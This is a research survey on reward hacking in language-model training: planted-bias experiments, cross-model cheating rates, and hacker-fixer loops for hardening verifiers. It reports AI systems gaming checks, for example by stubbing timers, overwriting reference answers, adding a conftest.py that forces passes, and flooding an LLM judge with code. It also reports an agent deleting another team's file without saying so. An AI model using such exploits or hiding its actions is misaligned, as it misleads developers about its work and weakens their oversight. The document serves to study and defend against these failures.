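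The last column shows how often Qwen3-4B produced each feature when Wang and colleagues asked for it. The model could praise its own answers 95% of the time, so only the inducement was missing during the more than 450 steps that self-praise took to take hold. The format was harder for the model to produce, and that exploit spread more slowly once it had started, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the top-scoring answers. Doubling the bonus barely changed that rate.

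An auditor who read the rollouts from the first 60 steps would have seen no hacking in any of the eight runs. Telling the starting model to praise its own answers would have exposed the self-praise bias within a few attempts, but the auditor would have had to think of self-praise first. Although the exploit appeared late, it still did harm: training with the self-praise bias on HealthBench tasks lowered the model's benchmark score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without any bias raised it to 47.4.

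Planting a flaw guarantees that an exploit exists, so these runs can't measure how often real environments contain one. The planted biases are also much easier to exploit than most flaws in a terminal task. Any language model can add a sentence of self-praise, while faking the virtual display required building packages that the package manager would accept. CHERRL is therefore better evidence about delay and inducement than about skill, and for long exploits it probably understates what an early checkpoint would miss. Wang and colleagues also tested only one bias at a time, while a real judge has many small biases at once. The order in which exploits appear seems more likely to carry over to other environments, because it depends on which behaviours earn reward together, which matters in any environment.

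### An exploit of the Gaia2 verifier

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that nobody planted. Gaia2 is a benchmark in which an agent uses the apps on a simulated smartphone, such as email and a calendar. Its verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a reference list. It requires an exact match for details like the identity of an email and uses a language model to judge free text. In the search tasks, a correct solution contains only one action that changes something, the message that gives the user the answer.

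When Froger and colleagues used the verifier as the reward for reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill that message with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. In one example, the agent starts to name the contact with the most calendar events but writes template code where the name should be. The code overwhelmed the judging model, which accepted answers it should have rejected. Froger and colleagues added a general check on message style, which stopped the hacking in later experiments.

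They also tested the verifier in more conventional ways. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, it agreed with the human labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. They also altered copies of the reference actions and checked that the verifier could tell the valid ones from the invalid ones. Whether they ran these tests before or after the exploit appeared, neither was likely to find one like it. Agents don't normally answer a question about a calendar with a page of template code, and nobody would think to include such an answer in a set of altered actions. A 1% error rate on ordinary attempts is weak evidence of how often the verifier will fail against a policy that training has rewarded for finding its errors.

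Gaia2 is the most realistic of these cases, but it involves only one exploit of one verifier, and that verifier's weak part was a language model used as a judge. A verifier that only runs tests would not fail in this way, though it might well have other flaws. The growing complexity of the code suggests that the agent developed the exploit in stages, with training reinforcing each successful version before the next appeared. If so, an early checkpoint might have produced only a crude version that the judge would have rejected.

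### The earlier checkpoint as a probe

An earlier checkpoint shares many of the final policy's habits, and Lyu and colleagues found that a policy's habits influence which exploit takes hold first. Similarly, in CHERRL, data from the first 60 steps roughly predicted the order in which the biases took hold.

Auditors can prompt a checkpoint into some behaviours it has not yet learned, but not others. Telling it to cheat should be enough to produce self-praise or the odd number in the o3 task. But a prompt can't supply a missing skill, so a checkpoint that can't decode the Brainfuck hint will fail however auditors word the request. Hints also help only with exploits that somebody has already thought of, and nobody had thought of the code in the Gaia2 messages.

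Auditors could also use the checkpoint's rollouts to test whether the proxy reward tracks the true reward. Pan and colleagues compared checkpoints from the first 1% of training with those that later achieved the highest proxy reward. In most cases the two rewards were strongly correlated at the early checkpoint. The correlation was somewhat weaker at the later one but still high, even where the policy was hacking. Only the ramp task had a negative correlation. An auditor who treated a high correlation as a pass would have cleared most of the flawed rewards. A correlation shows only whether attempts that score higher on one reward also score higher on the other, which can remain true even as the average true reward drops.

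A checkpoint may be more useful as a baseline for comparison than as an attacker. Pan and colleagues tried this by measuring how much a policy's choice of actions differed from that of a small or medium-sized policy they trusted. On one traffic task, their measure ranked a hacking policy as more suspicious than a harmless one 89% of the time. On the ramp task, it did so only 53% of the time, which is close to guessing.

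Wang and colleagues had more success with a language-model agent that compared rollouts from early and late in a run. The better version of the agent detected hacking in all six runs where it occurred and dated the start to within 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that judged each sampled checkpoint separately missed the hacking in three of those runs. But this kind of comparison works only after the policy has started to hack.

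The best checkpoint for a pre-use audit is probably one from late in the developer's previous run, taken before safety training and instructed to cheat. It would already have many of the skills and much of the attention to graders that o3 acquired during capability training. The developer could repeat the audit as the new run produces checkpoints. It would have to do so often, because the direct probes in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* forecast hacking only 20 steps ahead, and self-praise in CHERRL took hold more than 400 steps after the period that Wang and colleagues used for their odds ratios.

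Prompting still leaves out the reinforcement that built up the Gaia2 exploit. To include it, developers could train the checkpoint against the verifier in a trial run, check the resulting model for exploits and then discard it. The length of the trial would matter greatly. With the biases in CHERRL, a 60-step trial would have revealed none of the six exploits that eventually took hold, and a 120-step trial would have revealed three.

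## Comparisons across models: do hacking rates rise with capability?

The training experiments followed particular policies as they learned from a flawed reward. Researchers can also give many finished models the same exploitable tasks and count how often each one cheats. Several groups have done this without telling the models to cheat, so their counts measure propensity.

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, found that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks (cited in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026). That August, METR tested the newer GPT-5 on RE-Bench and a second collection called HCAST. GPT-5 hacked in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%, according to *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026). In 2026, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested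 before, according to the news site Forkast. The mix of tasks changed between tests, so the size of each change is unreliable. Still, METR's rates fell and then rose while OpenAI's models kept improving, so hacking doesn't appear to rise steadily with capability.

### Reinforcement learning and the Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks that imitate ordinary technical work. In one task, the agent must find the entries in a 50-megabyte server log that meet certain conditions. An honest solution takes about eight commands. In one run, o3 instead used two commands to list the contents of its folder, find a file of answers meant for the grader, and copy the answers. A program reads the record of every run and flags actions like this as exploits.

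Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never used an exploit on the standard tasks, while o3 did so in 11.8% of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. These differences have little to do with ability, since Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and o3 87.9%. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success rate and exploit rate is about 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from no relationship with so few models. The success rate is also an imperfect measure of ability, because a run that copies the right answers counts as a success.

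Differences in training explain hacking rates better than differences in capability do. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero used an exploit in 13.9% of runs, about 23 times V3's rate of 0.6%, and its rate was higher in all four families of tasks. The models' success rates were much closer, at 81.2% for R1-Zero and 77.8% for V3. Thaman cautions that the two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

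Similarly, at the other three companies, the models that Thaman classes as relying more on reinforcement learning for reasoning hacked more than the same company's other models. However, Thaman could check the training documentation only for DeepSeek, so the classification is partly a judgement. Across successive releases of Anthropic's Sonnet models, the hacking rate rose from 0.6% to 3.9% and then fell to zero.

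Thaman also linked steps into chains, in which each step needs the output of the one before. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped to an average of 8.1% at five and then levelled off. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against criteria the agent cannot see, and Thaman attributes the jump to the agent no longer being able to test its own work. Chain length may therefore not be the main cause. A policy in training often can't see its verifier's tests either, so even short training tasks may create the same incentive.

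### Comparisons that show no rise

Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. Each problem came in a folder with some of its test cases and the script that runs them. An agent could cheat by editing these files, or by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Across ten models in the same set-up, hacking rates showed no significant trend with release date. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as coding ability rose. But the problems stayed the same while the models improved, so Gabor and colleagues could not rule out that stronger models hack on harder tasks instead.

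*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers cybersecurity tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to break into a simulated system within set limits. Every model that AISI analysed sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for a solution or attacking the software that ran the test. AISI found no clear trend in cheating as capability rises, and thinks that training techniques, including alignment training, strongly affect how often a model cheats.

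AISI counted these attempts with another language model, which may have missed some. If stronger models cheat in ways that are harder to spot, the undercount will be largest for them and could hide a rise in cheating with capability. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, concludes from recent evidence that more capable models do hack in more sophisticated ways. The lack of a trend in detected cheating is therefore weaker evidence against such a rise than it first appears.

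Roth and colleagues avoided the detection problem by planting the exploits themselves. They used text games such as Wordle, in which the player guesses a five-letter word, and gave the agent a folder of files to browse. Depending on the game, the folder might contain the answer, source code with an exploitable bug, or the opponent's private instructions. A program recorded every use of a planted exploit, but it couldn't distinguish cheating from curiosity, and the instructions didn't forbid opening other files.

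Twelve models played series of three games. The share of series with at least one hack, averaged over the types of exploit, ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Across models, the correlation between this share and the share of games won without hacking is about 0.33, or about 0.08 without Gemma 4 31B, the weakest player. A model's rate for one exploit was also a poor predictor of its rate for another. In single-player games, o3 read the hidden answer in 29% of series, but it never read its opponent's instructions in two-player games. GLM-5.1 read the hidden answer in 10% of series and its opponent's instructions in 60%.

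In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published a comparison of newer models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. At the high end are Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

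OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates, so a developer's methods seem to matter a great deal. Those methods can also change quickly or differ between a company's models. Gray Swan puts Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%, roughly an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Some of what Gray Swan counts would not be an exploit of a verifier. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. The agent crossed a boundary, which a developer would want to know about, but it did free up the space rather than fake the result.

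### Cheating and poor workmanship

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found that stronger models do better. They had coding agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests that check each feature separately. Zhao and colleagues then ran hidden tests that combine the same features, and defined

reward hacking gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

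Both weak and strong models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones, as ranked by the general knowledge exam MMLU, passed more of the hidden tests. They therefore had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden pass rates. This gap tended to grow with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though with a lot of scatter.

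Most of this gap comes from programming mistakes rather than deliberate cheating. When agents built a database, they often wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the results. Each part passed its own test, but the parts could not work together in a single query. One such database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, and Zhao and colleagues say this was not a deliberate hack. A more capable agent will make fewer of these mistakes, so the gap would shrink even if the tendency to cheat stayed the same.

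An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, shows how much hacking rates depend on the definition of a hack. Models tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. The study counted a hack whenever the new version ran faster in isolation but did not speed up the training of a full model. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 hacked in 84% of cases, compared with none on Thaman's standard tasks. But this definition also counts good-faith improvements to one component that turn out not to speed up the whole system.

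The database still matters to an auditor because the verifier gave it full marks even though it did not meet the instructions. Training would therefore reinforce the faulty design whether or not the model meant to cheat. *SpecBench* cannot show whether stronger policies are less likely to use an exploit when they recognise it as one.

Deliberate exploits were rare, but one illustrates the effect of selection. OpenAI's Codex agent, given the task of writing a compiler, first wrote a genuine one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and printed their stored results. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, which was the table.

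Reinforcement learning selects by score in much the same way. In the graphics-chip experiments, the models did not change, but the gap between the share of tasks that improved on the visible measure and the share that improved on the real one widened from 26.4 percentage points after ten steps of optimisation to 57.8 after a hundred.

| Study | Models | What counts as hacking | Range of results | Relation to capability |
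|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | 13 | Flagged actions, such as reading the grader's files | 0% to 13.9% of runs | Weak; a stronger link with reinforcement learning |
| Gabor and colleagues | 10, plus three commercial agents | Hard-coding answers or altering tests | 0.7% to 2.1% for the commercial agents on sound problems | No significant trend over time; a fall among Anthropic's reasoning models |
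| Roth and colleagues | 12 | Using a planted exploit | 8.5% to 28.5% of series | Weak |
| Gray Swan | 20 | Cheating, including crossing boundaries | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs | Seven lowest rates all from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | Visible score minus hidden score | Gaps of up to 100 points | Gap shrinks as capability rises |

### Why ability can rise while hacking falls

Differences in definition explain only part of the conflict. The rest makes more sense if the unprompted hacking rate is the product of three probabilities:

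hacking rate = P(looks for a shortcut) × P(finds one that works) × P(uses it)

where each probability is conditional on the step before. A more capable model is better at finding a shortcut that works. But it has less reason to look for one on tasks that it can solve honestly, and alignment training may make it less willing to use one. Suppose a weak model looks for a shortcut on 50% of tasks, finds one 20% of the time and uses half of those it finds. Its hacking rate is 5%. A stronger model might look on only 10% of tasks, find a shortcut 80% of the time and use a tenth of those. Its hacking rate is 0.8%, although it is four times as good at finding exploits.

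Roth and colleagues gave models more reason to look for exploits by making puzzles harder while leaving the same exploits available. They cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two and made two other puzzles harder in similar ways. For most models and games, the hacking rate rose steadily with difficulty.

Thaman found the same with harder versions of the benchmark tasks. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls on these, up from 12, while the available exploits stayed the same. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. It went from 0.6% to 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Chance could explain the increase for Opus alone, but it is unlikely to explain a rise in all 13 models.

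A strong model can therefore look honest on a fixed set of tasks only because it can now solve them. This makes the fall in hacking rates among Anthropic's models in *EvilGenie* less reassuring. Such benchmarks are also a poor guide to training, since developers try to avoid tasks that the policy already finds easy. The policy spends much of its training on problems it often fails to solve honestly, where a shortcut would increase its reward the most.

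A faulty verifier can raise hacking rates, as a hard task can. Nine of the problems in *EvilGenie* have tests that reject some correct answers or contradict the problem statement. GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on one of the 145 sound problems (0.7%) and four of the nine faulty ones. The sample is very small, but the result is consistent with the effect of difficulty. Checking that a verifier accepts honest solutions may therefore also reduce hacking.

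*ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark from October 2025, alters tests so that no correct program can pass them and a model can pass only by cheating. According to Gabor and colleagues, GPT-5 cheated on about 0% of the altered contest problems and Claude Sonnet 4 on about 5%. They suggest that a model may be more willing to hard-code an answer that is correct but unexpected than one that is wrong. Thaman describes *ImpossibleBench* as a test of the ability to fake a result. However, the benchmark's instructions forbid changing the tests, so a model with a rate of zero may be able to cheat without doing so.

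A model can also miss an exploit that it is able to find. In another experiment, Roth and colleagues hid the answer to Wordle at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level the prompt gave its location, and at the hardest the file was encrypted and placed among decoys. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 used the answer in every run at the easiest level but never at the other five. The second level required only that they list the contents of their own folder, which they were able to do, so they probably missed the answer because they didn't look. An auditor who ran either model without a hint would have recorded a rate of 0% for an exploit that the model always used when told the location.

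The last factor, whether a model uses what it finds, is the hardest to observe. If a model doesn't cheat, a count of hacks can't show whether it missed the exploit or decided against using it, but its written reasoning sometimes can. In one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that a guess shorter than five letters would reveal part of the answer. It rejected this trick as against the rules, then started looking for where the game stored the word. A count of successful hacks would miss the first exploit, although the model had described it in full. Auditors can learn from such passages, but AISI found that models often didn't mention their cheating in their reasoning.

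None of these benchmarks measures all three factors for the same models, so they can't prove that alignment training makes models use exploits less even as they get better at finding them. But the results are more consistent with that explanation than with a decline in ability. Roth and colleagues told models not to exploit bugs or take unintended shortcuts, which doesn't make them worse at finding bugs, and the hacking rate fell for every model, though not to zero.

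### Clean records in exploitable environments

Many environments in these benchmarks have known exploits, so the benchmarks also provide a rough test of whether unprompted rollouts work as an audit. Roth and colleagues put a file containing the answer in each of 11 single-player games. GPT-5.4 played five series of each game and did not open the file in any of the 55 series. An auditor who relied on those records would have cleared all 11 games. Yet GPT-5.4 was sometimes willing to cheat, since it used a planted bug in 28% of series in the games that had one.

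A strong model with a good reputation may be especially misleading in this kind of check. Claude Opus 4.5 used none of the exploits that o3 found in Thaman's standard tasks. Its true exploit rate could still be as high as 1.3% within Thaman's margin of error, which is high enough to matter over a long training run.

The policy trained in an environment may also behave more like DeepSeek-R1-Zero or the late o3 checkpoint than like released models. Low hacking rates in released models are therefore weak evidence of how often that policy will cheat.

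When auditors tell a probe to cheat, they should record every exploit it describes, including those it does not use. If they also collect unprompted rollouts, they should use tasks that the probe often fails. Even on those tasks, a low hacking rate does not show that the environment is sound.

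## Environments cleared by weaker models, attacked by stronger ones

Two studies directly tested whether a weak auditor finds the exploits that a stronger model would use, which the rates at which finished models cheat unprompted don't show. In both studies, a weaker model attacked and repaired environments until it found nothing more or ran out of rounds, and then stronger models attacked the result. In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the weaker model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 as the stronger ones. In October, Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra to make the repairs, and GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to test them. All six members of the June team also worked on the October study, so it isn't an independent replication.

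### The hacker-fixer loop

Both studies split the audit between several language-model agents, in a procedure called the *hacker-fixer loop*. Before it starts, a *solver* attempts the original task honestly, and the researchers exclude the task if the solver fails. Each round then runs as follows:

1. A *hacker* tries to earn the reward without doing the task. It has up to three attempts, and after a failed one it can read a summary of what it tried and how the verifier responded.
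2. A *fixer* studies the successful attack and edits the verifier or the workspace to block it.
3. The system checks that honest solutions still pass. In the June study, a solver attempts the repaired task once. In the October study, the repair must also get past a reviewing model and a replay of stored honest solutions.
4. If the repair passes, the hacker attacks the new version in the next round. If it fails, the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

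The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds of attack and repair (ten in June, fifteen in October), or earlier if all three of the hacker's attempts fail. An environment that survives all three attempts receives the status "robust". Zeng and colleagues added the conditions that the fixer must have made at least one accepted repair and that no earlier attack on the current version may have reached the required reward. Otherwise, an environment could be marked "robust" after a hacker broke it and then failed to repeat the attack, even though the repair in between was unsuccessful.

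Three failed attempts are still weak evidence that an environment has no exploit, since a hacker that succeeds 30% of the time will fail all three about a third of the time.

A weak hacker finds more exploits when it can read the verifier's source code. Zeng and colleagues allowed this throughout, while Zhong and colleagues withdrew access after the eighth round so that the last attacks would resemble those of a policy in training. Sharing repairs between tasks that use the same test software also helps the hacker find more. For example, if the fixer on one task protects the timer, the fixers on other tasks can copy the change. In the June study, rounds that copied repairs without a new attack didn't count towards the limit of ten.

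### A false all-clear on KernelBench

In KernelBench, a model's task is to write a faster version of a standard calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, for a graphics chip. The verifier compares the new program's output with that of a reference program. The reward is the speed-up, which is the reference program's running time divided by the new program's. One exploit replaces Python's timer with a function that always returns zero, so even a slow program appears infinitely fast.

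Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on KernelBench with and without the two additions. The tasks share one verifier, so the researchers tested the repaired versions on a single task, matrix multiplication. They counted an attack as successful if the verifier accepted the output and reported a speed-up of at least 12. Each stronger model made 49 attacks without hints.

| Help given to Gemini 3 Flash | Outcome of the loop | Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate | Claude Opus 4.7's success rate |
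|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs made | – | 76% | 61% |
| None | Robust at round 2 | 20% | 61% |
| Shared repairs | Robust at round 5 | 0% | 6% |
| Source code | Robust at round 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Both | Still finding exploits after 14 rounds, including those that only copied repairs | 0% | 0% |

Without either addition, the loop classified the verifier as robust in the second round, yet Opus 4.7 succeeded exactly as often as before. Zhong and colleagues generated each attack program once and scored it against every version of the verifier, so the repairs apparently stopped none of Opus's attacks. Its success rate with hints also stayed the same, at 44%.

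Strength alone doesn't explain this failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the more successful attacker on the original verifier, but the same repairs cut its success rate from 76% to 20%. Flash and Pro are both Google models and probably tend towards the same exploits, so repairs against one also protect against the other. This is only one verifier, but the result suggests that audits should use models from more than one family, however strong those models are.

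The verifier was declared robust soonest in the set-up that left the most exploits open, and it was never declared robust in the set-up with both additions. An early declaration can mean only that the hacker failed to find the remaining exploits.

Even with source access, an audit can wrongly clear an environment, as a case from the October study shows. GPT-5.6-Terra was attacking and repairing a KernelBench task that averages the numbers in a large array. Its first attack overwrote the saved reference answers with zeros and returned zeros. After one repair, Terra read the saved answers instead, and after another, it altered the reference program. It then returned correct results when the verifier was checking them and zeros when it was timing them. Once the verifier checked every timed result, Terra computed the answer once and reused it, because each timed run had the same input.

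The fifth repair gave every run a fresh input. Terra's next three attacks failed, and the loop marked the task as robust. Opus 5 then moved the calculation to the computer's main processor and sent only tiny operations to the graphics chip. The verifier timed only the graphics chip, so it reported a large speed-up.

### What a weaker attacker leaves unbroken

The October study also compared attackers on unrepaired environments. Three models each made three unhinted attempts at each of 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of terminal tasks much like SETA's. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke 38 tasks (37.3%), GPT-5.6-Sol broke 70 (68.6%), and Opus 5 broke 89 (87.3%). Even if the two stronger attackers broke all 38 of the tasks that Gemini broke, Opus 5 must also have broken at least 51 of the 64 that Gemini did not, and GPT-5.6-Sol at least 32. An auditor who cleared those 64 tasks because Gemini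 failed to break them would therefore have been wrong about at least 51 of them, or about 80%.

More attempts would probably have helped Gemini only a little. It succeeded in 23.2% of its attempts. If that rate had been the same on every task, Gemini would have broken about 55% of the tasks with three attempts at each. It broke only 37%, and on those tasks it succeeded in an average of nearly two out of three attempts. Gemini probably lacked a workable exploit for most of the other tasks, though three attempts can't rule out one that rarely works.

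When Zeng and colleagues showed Gemini the verifier's source code, it broke 97 of the tasks (95.1%), including at least 59 of the 64 it had failed to break without the code. So Gemini was skilled enough to exploit nearly every verifier once it knew what the verifier checked. However, it may not have used the same exploits as Opus 5, since some exploits are easy to carry out but almost impossible to think of without the code.

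Zeng and colleagues chose 102 tasks that Luna could both solve and hack, so the percentages don't measure how much of Terminal Bench is exploitable. The comparison between attackers is still useful because all three faced the same tasks.

| Collection | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench, 102 tasks | 37.3% | 68.6% | 87.3% |
| SETA, 155 tasks | 91.0% | 89.0% | 99.4% |
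| KernelBench, 53 tasks | 88.7% | 100% | 98.1% |

These are the shares of unrepaired tasks that each model broke at least once without hints. The models differ little on SETA, where Gemini did slightly better than Sol. This may be because the SETA tasks came from the set that Bercovich and colleagues had already confirmed as hackable, using attackers that included Gemini 3.1 Pro. That selection would leave few tasks that Gemini can't break.

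Opus 5 broke at least 13 of the 14 SETA tasks that Gemini left unbroken. The SETA result therefore doesn't show that a weaker auditor is good enough for automatically generated environments. A fair test would need SETA tasks chosen without regard to whether any model had hacked them.

### What lists of known attacks catch and miss

Lists of known attacks work well for finding flaws that many tasks share. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues at UC Berkeley (2026) reviewed past cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes, including leaving answers where the agent can read them and trusting results that the agent could have altered. They then built BenchJack, a coding agent that searches a benchmark's code for these flaws and writes an exploit. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal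 run.

BenchJack earned near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, it needed only nine lines of code. The test runner automatically loads any file called `conftest.py`. SWE-bench restores certain files before testing but doesn't remove new ones, so an agent can add a `conftest.py` that changes every result to a pass.

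Most of the 219 flaws that BenchJack reported affect either one task or every task in a benchmark. Checking against a list works best for flaws that affect every task, because one exploit can then break all the tasks. Simple scripts find some of these flaws, for example by searching for places where the verifier runs the agent's code. Scripts are less effective at finding logic errors, such as a test that checks whether a report exists but not whether it is true.

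Wang and colleagues also found that repeating an old attack is a poor way to test a patch. After another agent had patched the benchmarks, the original exploits almost always failed. But a new BenchJack search showed that only four of the patches had reduced the share of hackable tasks by more than half. New exploits were easy to find on benchmarks that still had serious design flaws, such as running the agent and the verifier in the same process.

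Repeating the attack and repair on four better-designed benchmarks reduced the share of hackable tasks to below 10% on all four within three rounds, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. However, BenchJack was also the attacker used to measure these results, so zero means only that it could find no more exploits. Gemini 3 Flash also reached a point where it could find no more exploits on KernelBench.

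The October study shows how a list of known exploits can mislead once an environment has changed. Its hinted attackers received a list of eight, four of them from an earlier disclosure by the Berkeley group. All eight tamper with the test software. Zeng and colleagues then moved the verifier to a separate sandbox. The table gives success rates per attempt on the 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

| Attacker | Unhinted, original | Hinted, original | Unhinted, isolated | Hinted, isolated |
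|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 23.2% | 19.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% | 88.2% | 19.9% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 95.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% |

After isolation, the hints made all three attackers less successful. An auditor who used only the list would have measured a 3.9% success rate for Sol, which succeeded five times as often without it. The prompt had told the attackers that some of the listed exploits might no longer work and that they could adapt them, but they apparently still spent much of their effort on tampering that could no longer reach the verifier. The effect was even stronger on SETA, where Gemini succeeded in 63.2% of attempts without hints and 7.3% with them. On KernelBench, which had its own list of seven exploits, Opus 5 was the one small exception, succeeding in 3.8% of attempts with hints and 3.1% without.

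How much a list helps also depends on the model that uses it. On the original tasks, the same eight descriptions raised Opus 5's rate to 95.4% but didn't improve Gemini's. Gemini may have lacked the skill to turn the descriptions into working attacks. If so, a weak model's failed attacks are poor evidence even about known exploits that were described to it.

The eight exploits are also only a small part of what attackers do. Replacing or patching programs, the type of attack most similar to those on the list, appears in 428 of the 3,632 successful attacks that Bercovich and colleagues collected, or about 12%. Over 60% of the attacks passed the tests with a program that contained no real logic. An attacker has to write a new program of this kind for each task.

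### What hardening by weaker models achieved

Repairs by a weaker model stopped many attacks by stronger ones. After Gemini 3 Flash repaired 77 Terminal Bench tasks in the June study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate without hints fell from 39.2% to 16.7% per attempt and from 55.8% to 30.3% per task. The repairs were less effective when Pro was given a known exploit. Its success rate then fell only from about 50% to 39%, because the tests still ran in the same container as the agent.

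The October study isolated the verifier first and then had Luna attack and repair the 102 Terminal Bench tasks for up to fifteen rounds. Opus 5's success rates per attempt fell as follows:

| State of the environments | Unhinted attacks | Attacks with source access | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Verifier isolated | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
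| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Isolation accounts for most of the drop in successful unhinted attacks. The first five rounds of repair cut the remaining successes by more than half, and the next ten barely reduced them further. The success rate of attacks with source access kept falling slowly, but at the end Opus 5 still succeeded in 63.1% of them and broke 71.6% of the tasks at least once. The hardened environments therefore still contain many exploits, most of which Opus 5 doesn't find without seeing the code.

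On KernelBench, isolation included a separate timer that the submitted program could not easily alter, and this alone cut Opus 5's unhinted success rate from 93.1% to 3.1%. Terra's repairs brought it to zero, although Opus 5 still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts when it could read the source code. On SETA, Luna's repairs left Opus 5 with unhinted success rates of 35.1% per attempt and 50.3% per task. This was the worst result of the three collections, and it is probably the most relevant to developers because SETA is the only one made for training.

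Opus 5 originally broke 295 tasks across the three collections without hints. After hardening, it failed to break 201 of them in any of three attempts. Most of the remaining 94 are SETA tasks.

SETA task 1301 shows how repairs can add up to a good defence. The task is to write a program that shuts down its worker processes gracefully and forcibly stops any that don't respond. Luna first faked the log entries that recorded a shutdown. After a repair, it rewrote the unresponsive worker to exit when asked. It then started other processes under the workers' names, and finally wrote replacement workers that imitated the tested behaviour. After the fourth repair, the submitted program ran without permission to change the original workers. Opus 5, with the source code in view, had broken both the original task and the isolated version in three out of three attempts, but it failed in all three attempts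 against the final version.

To test whether attack and repair need to alternate, Zeng and colleagues also collected up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated environment and then made a single repair, with the same checks on honest solutions. Opus 5's attack success rate was then 24.5% without hints and 83.3% with source access, about 12 and 20 percentage points higher than after the full loop. In one code-repair task, the single repair added tests but still relied on a comparison function that the agent could replace with one that does nothing. The loop's hacker found this weakness by attacking the repaired version. However, the full loop cost about six times as much, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computing.

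### Source access as compensation for a weaker model

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of the loop and found that Luna's access to the source code was one of the most important parts. The table shows Opus 5's final success rates per attempt on the 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

| Version of the loop | Unhinted attacks | Hinted attacks | Attacks with source access | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
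| Full loop | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Luna cannot read the verifier | 25.8% | 15.7% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| Fixer cannot change which files reach the verifier | 24.2% | 14.1% | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| Verifier not isolated | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| No checks on repairs | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

Without the verifier's source code, Luna, the weak hacker, made little progress beyond isolation. Opus 5's unhinted success rate was 30.1% before the first repair, 26.8% after two rounds and 25.8% after fifteen, so the last thirteen rounds lowered it by only one percentage point. Letting Luna read the verifier halved the final rate. Source access raises the cost from $0.54 to $1.45 a task, but both sums are small.

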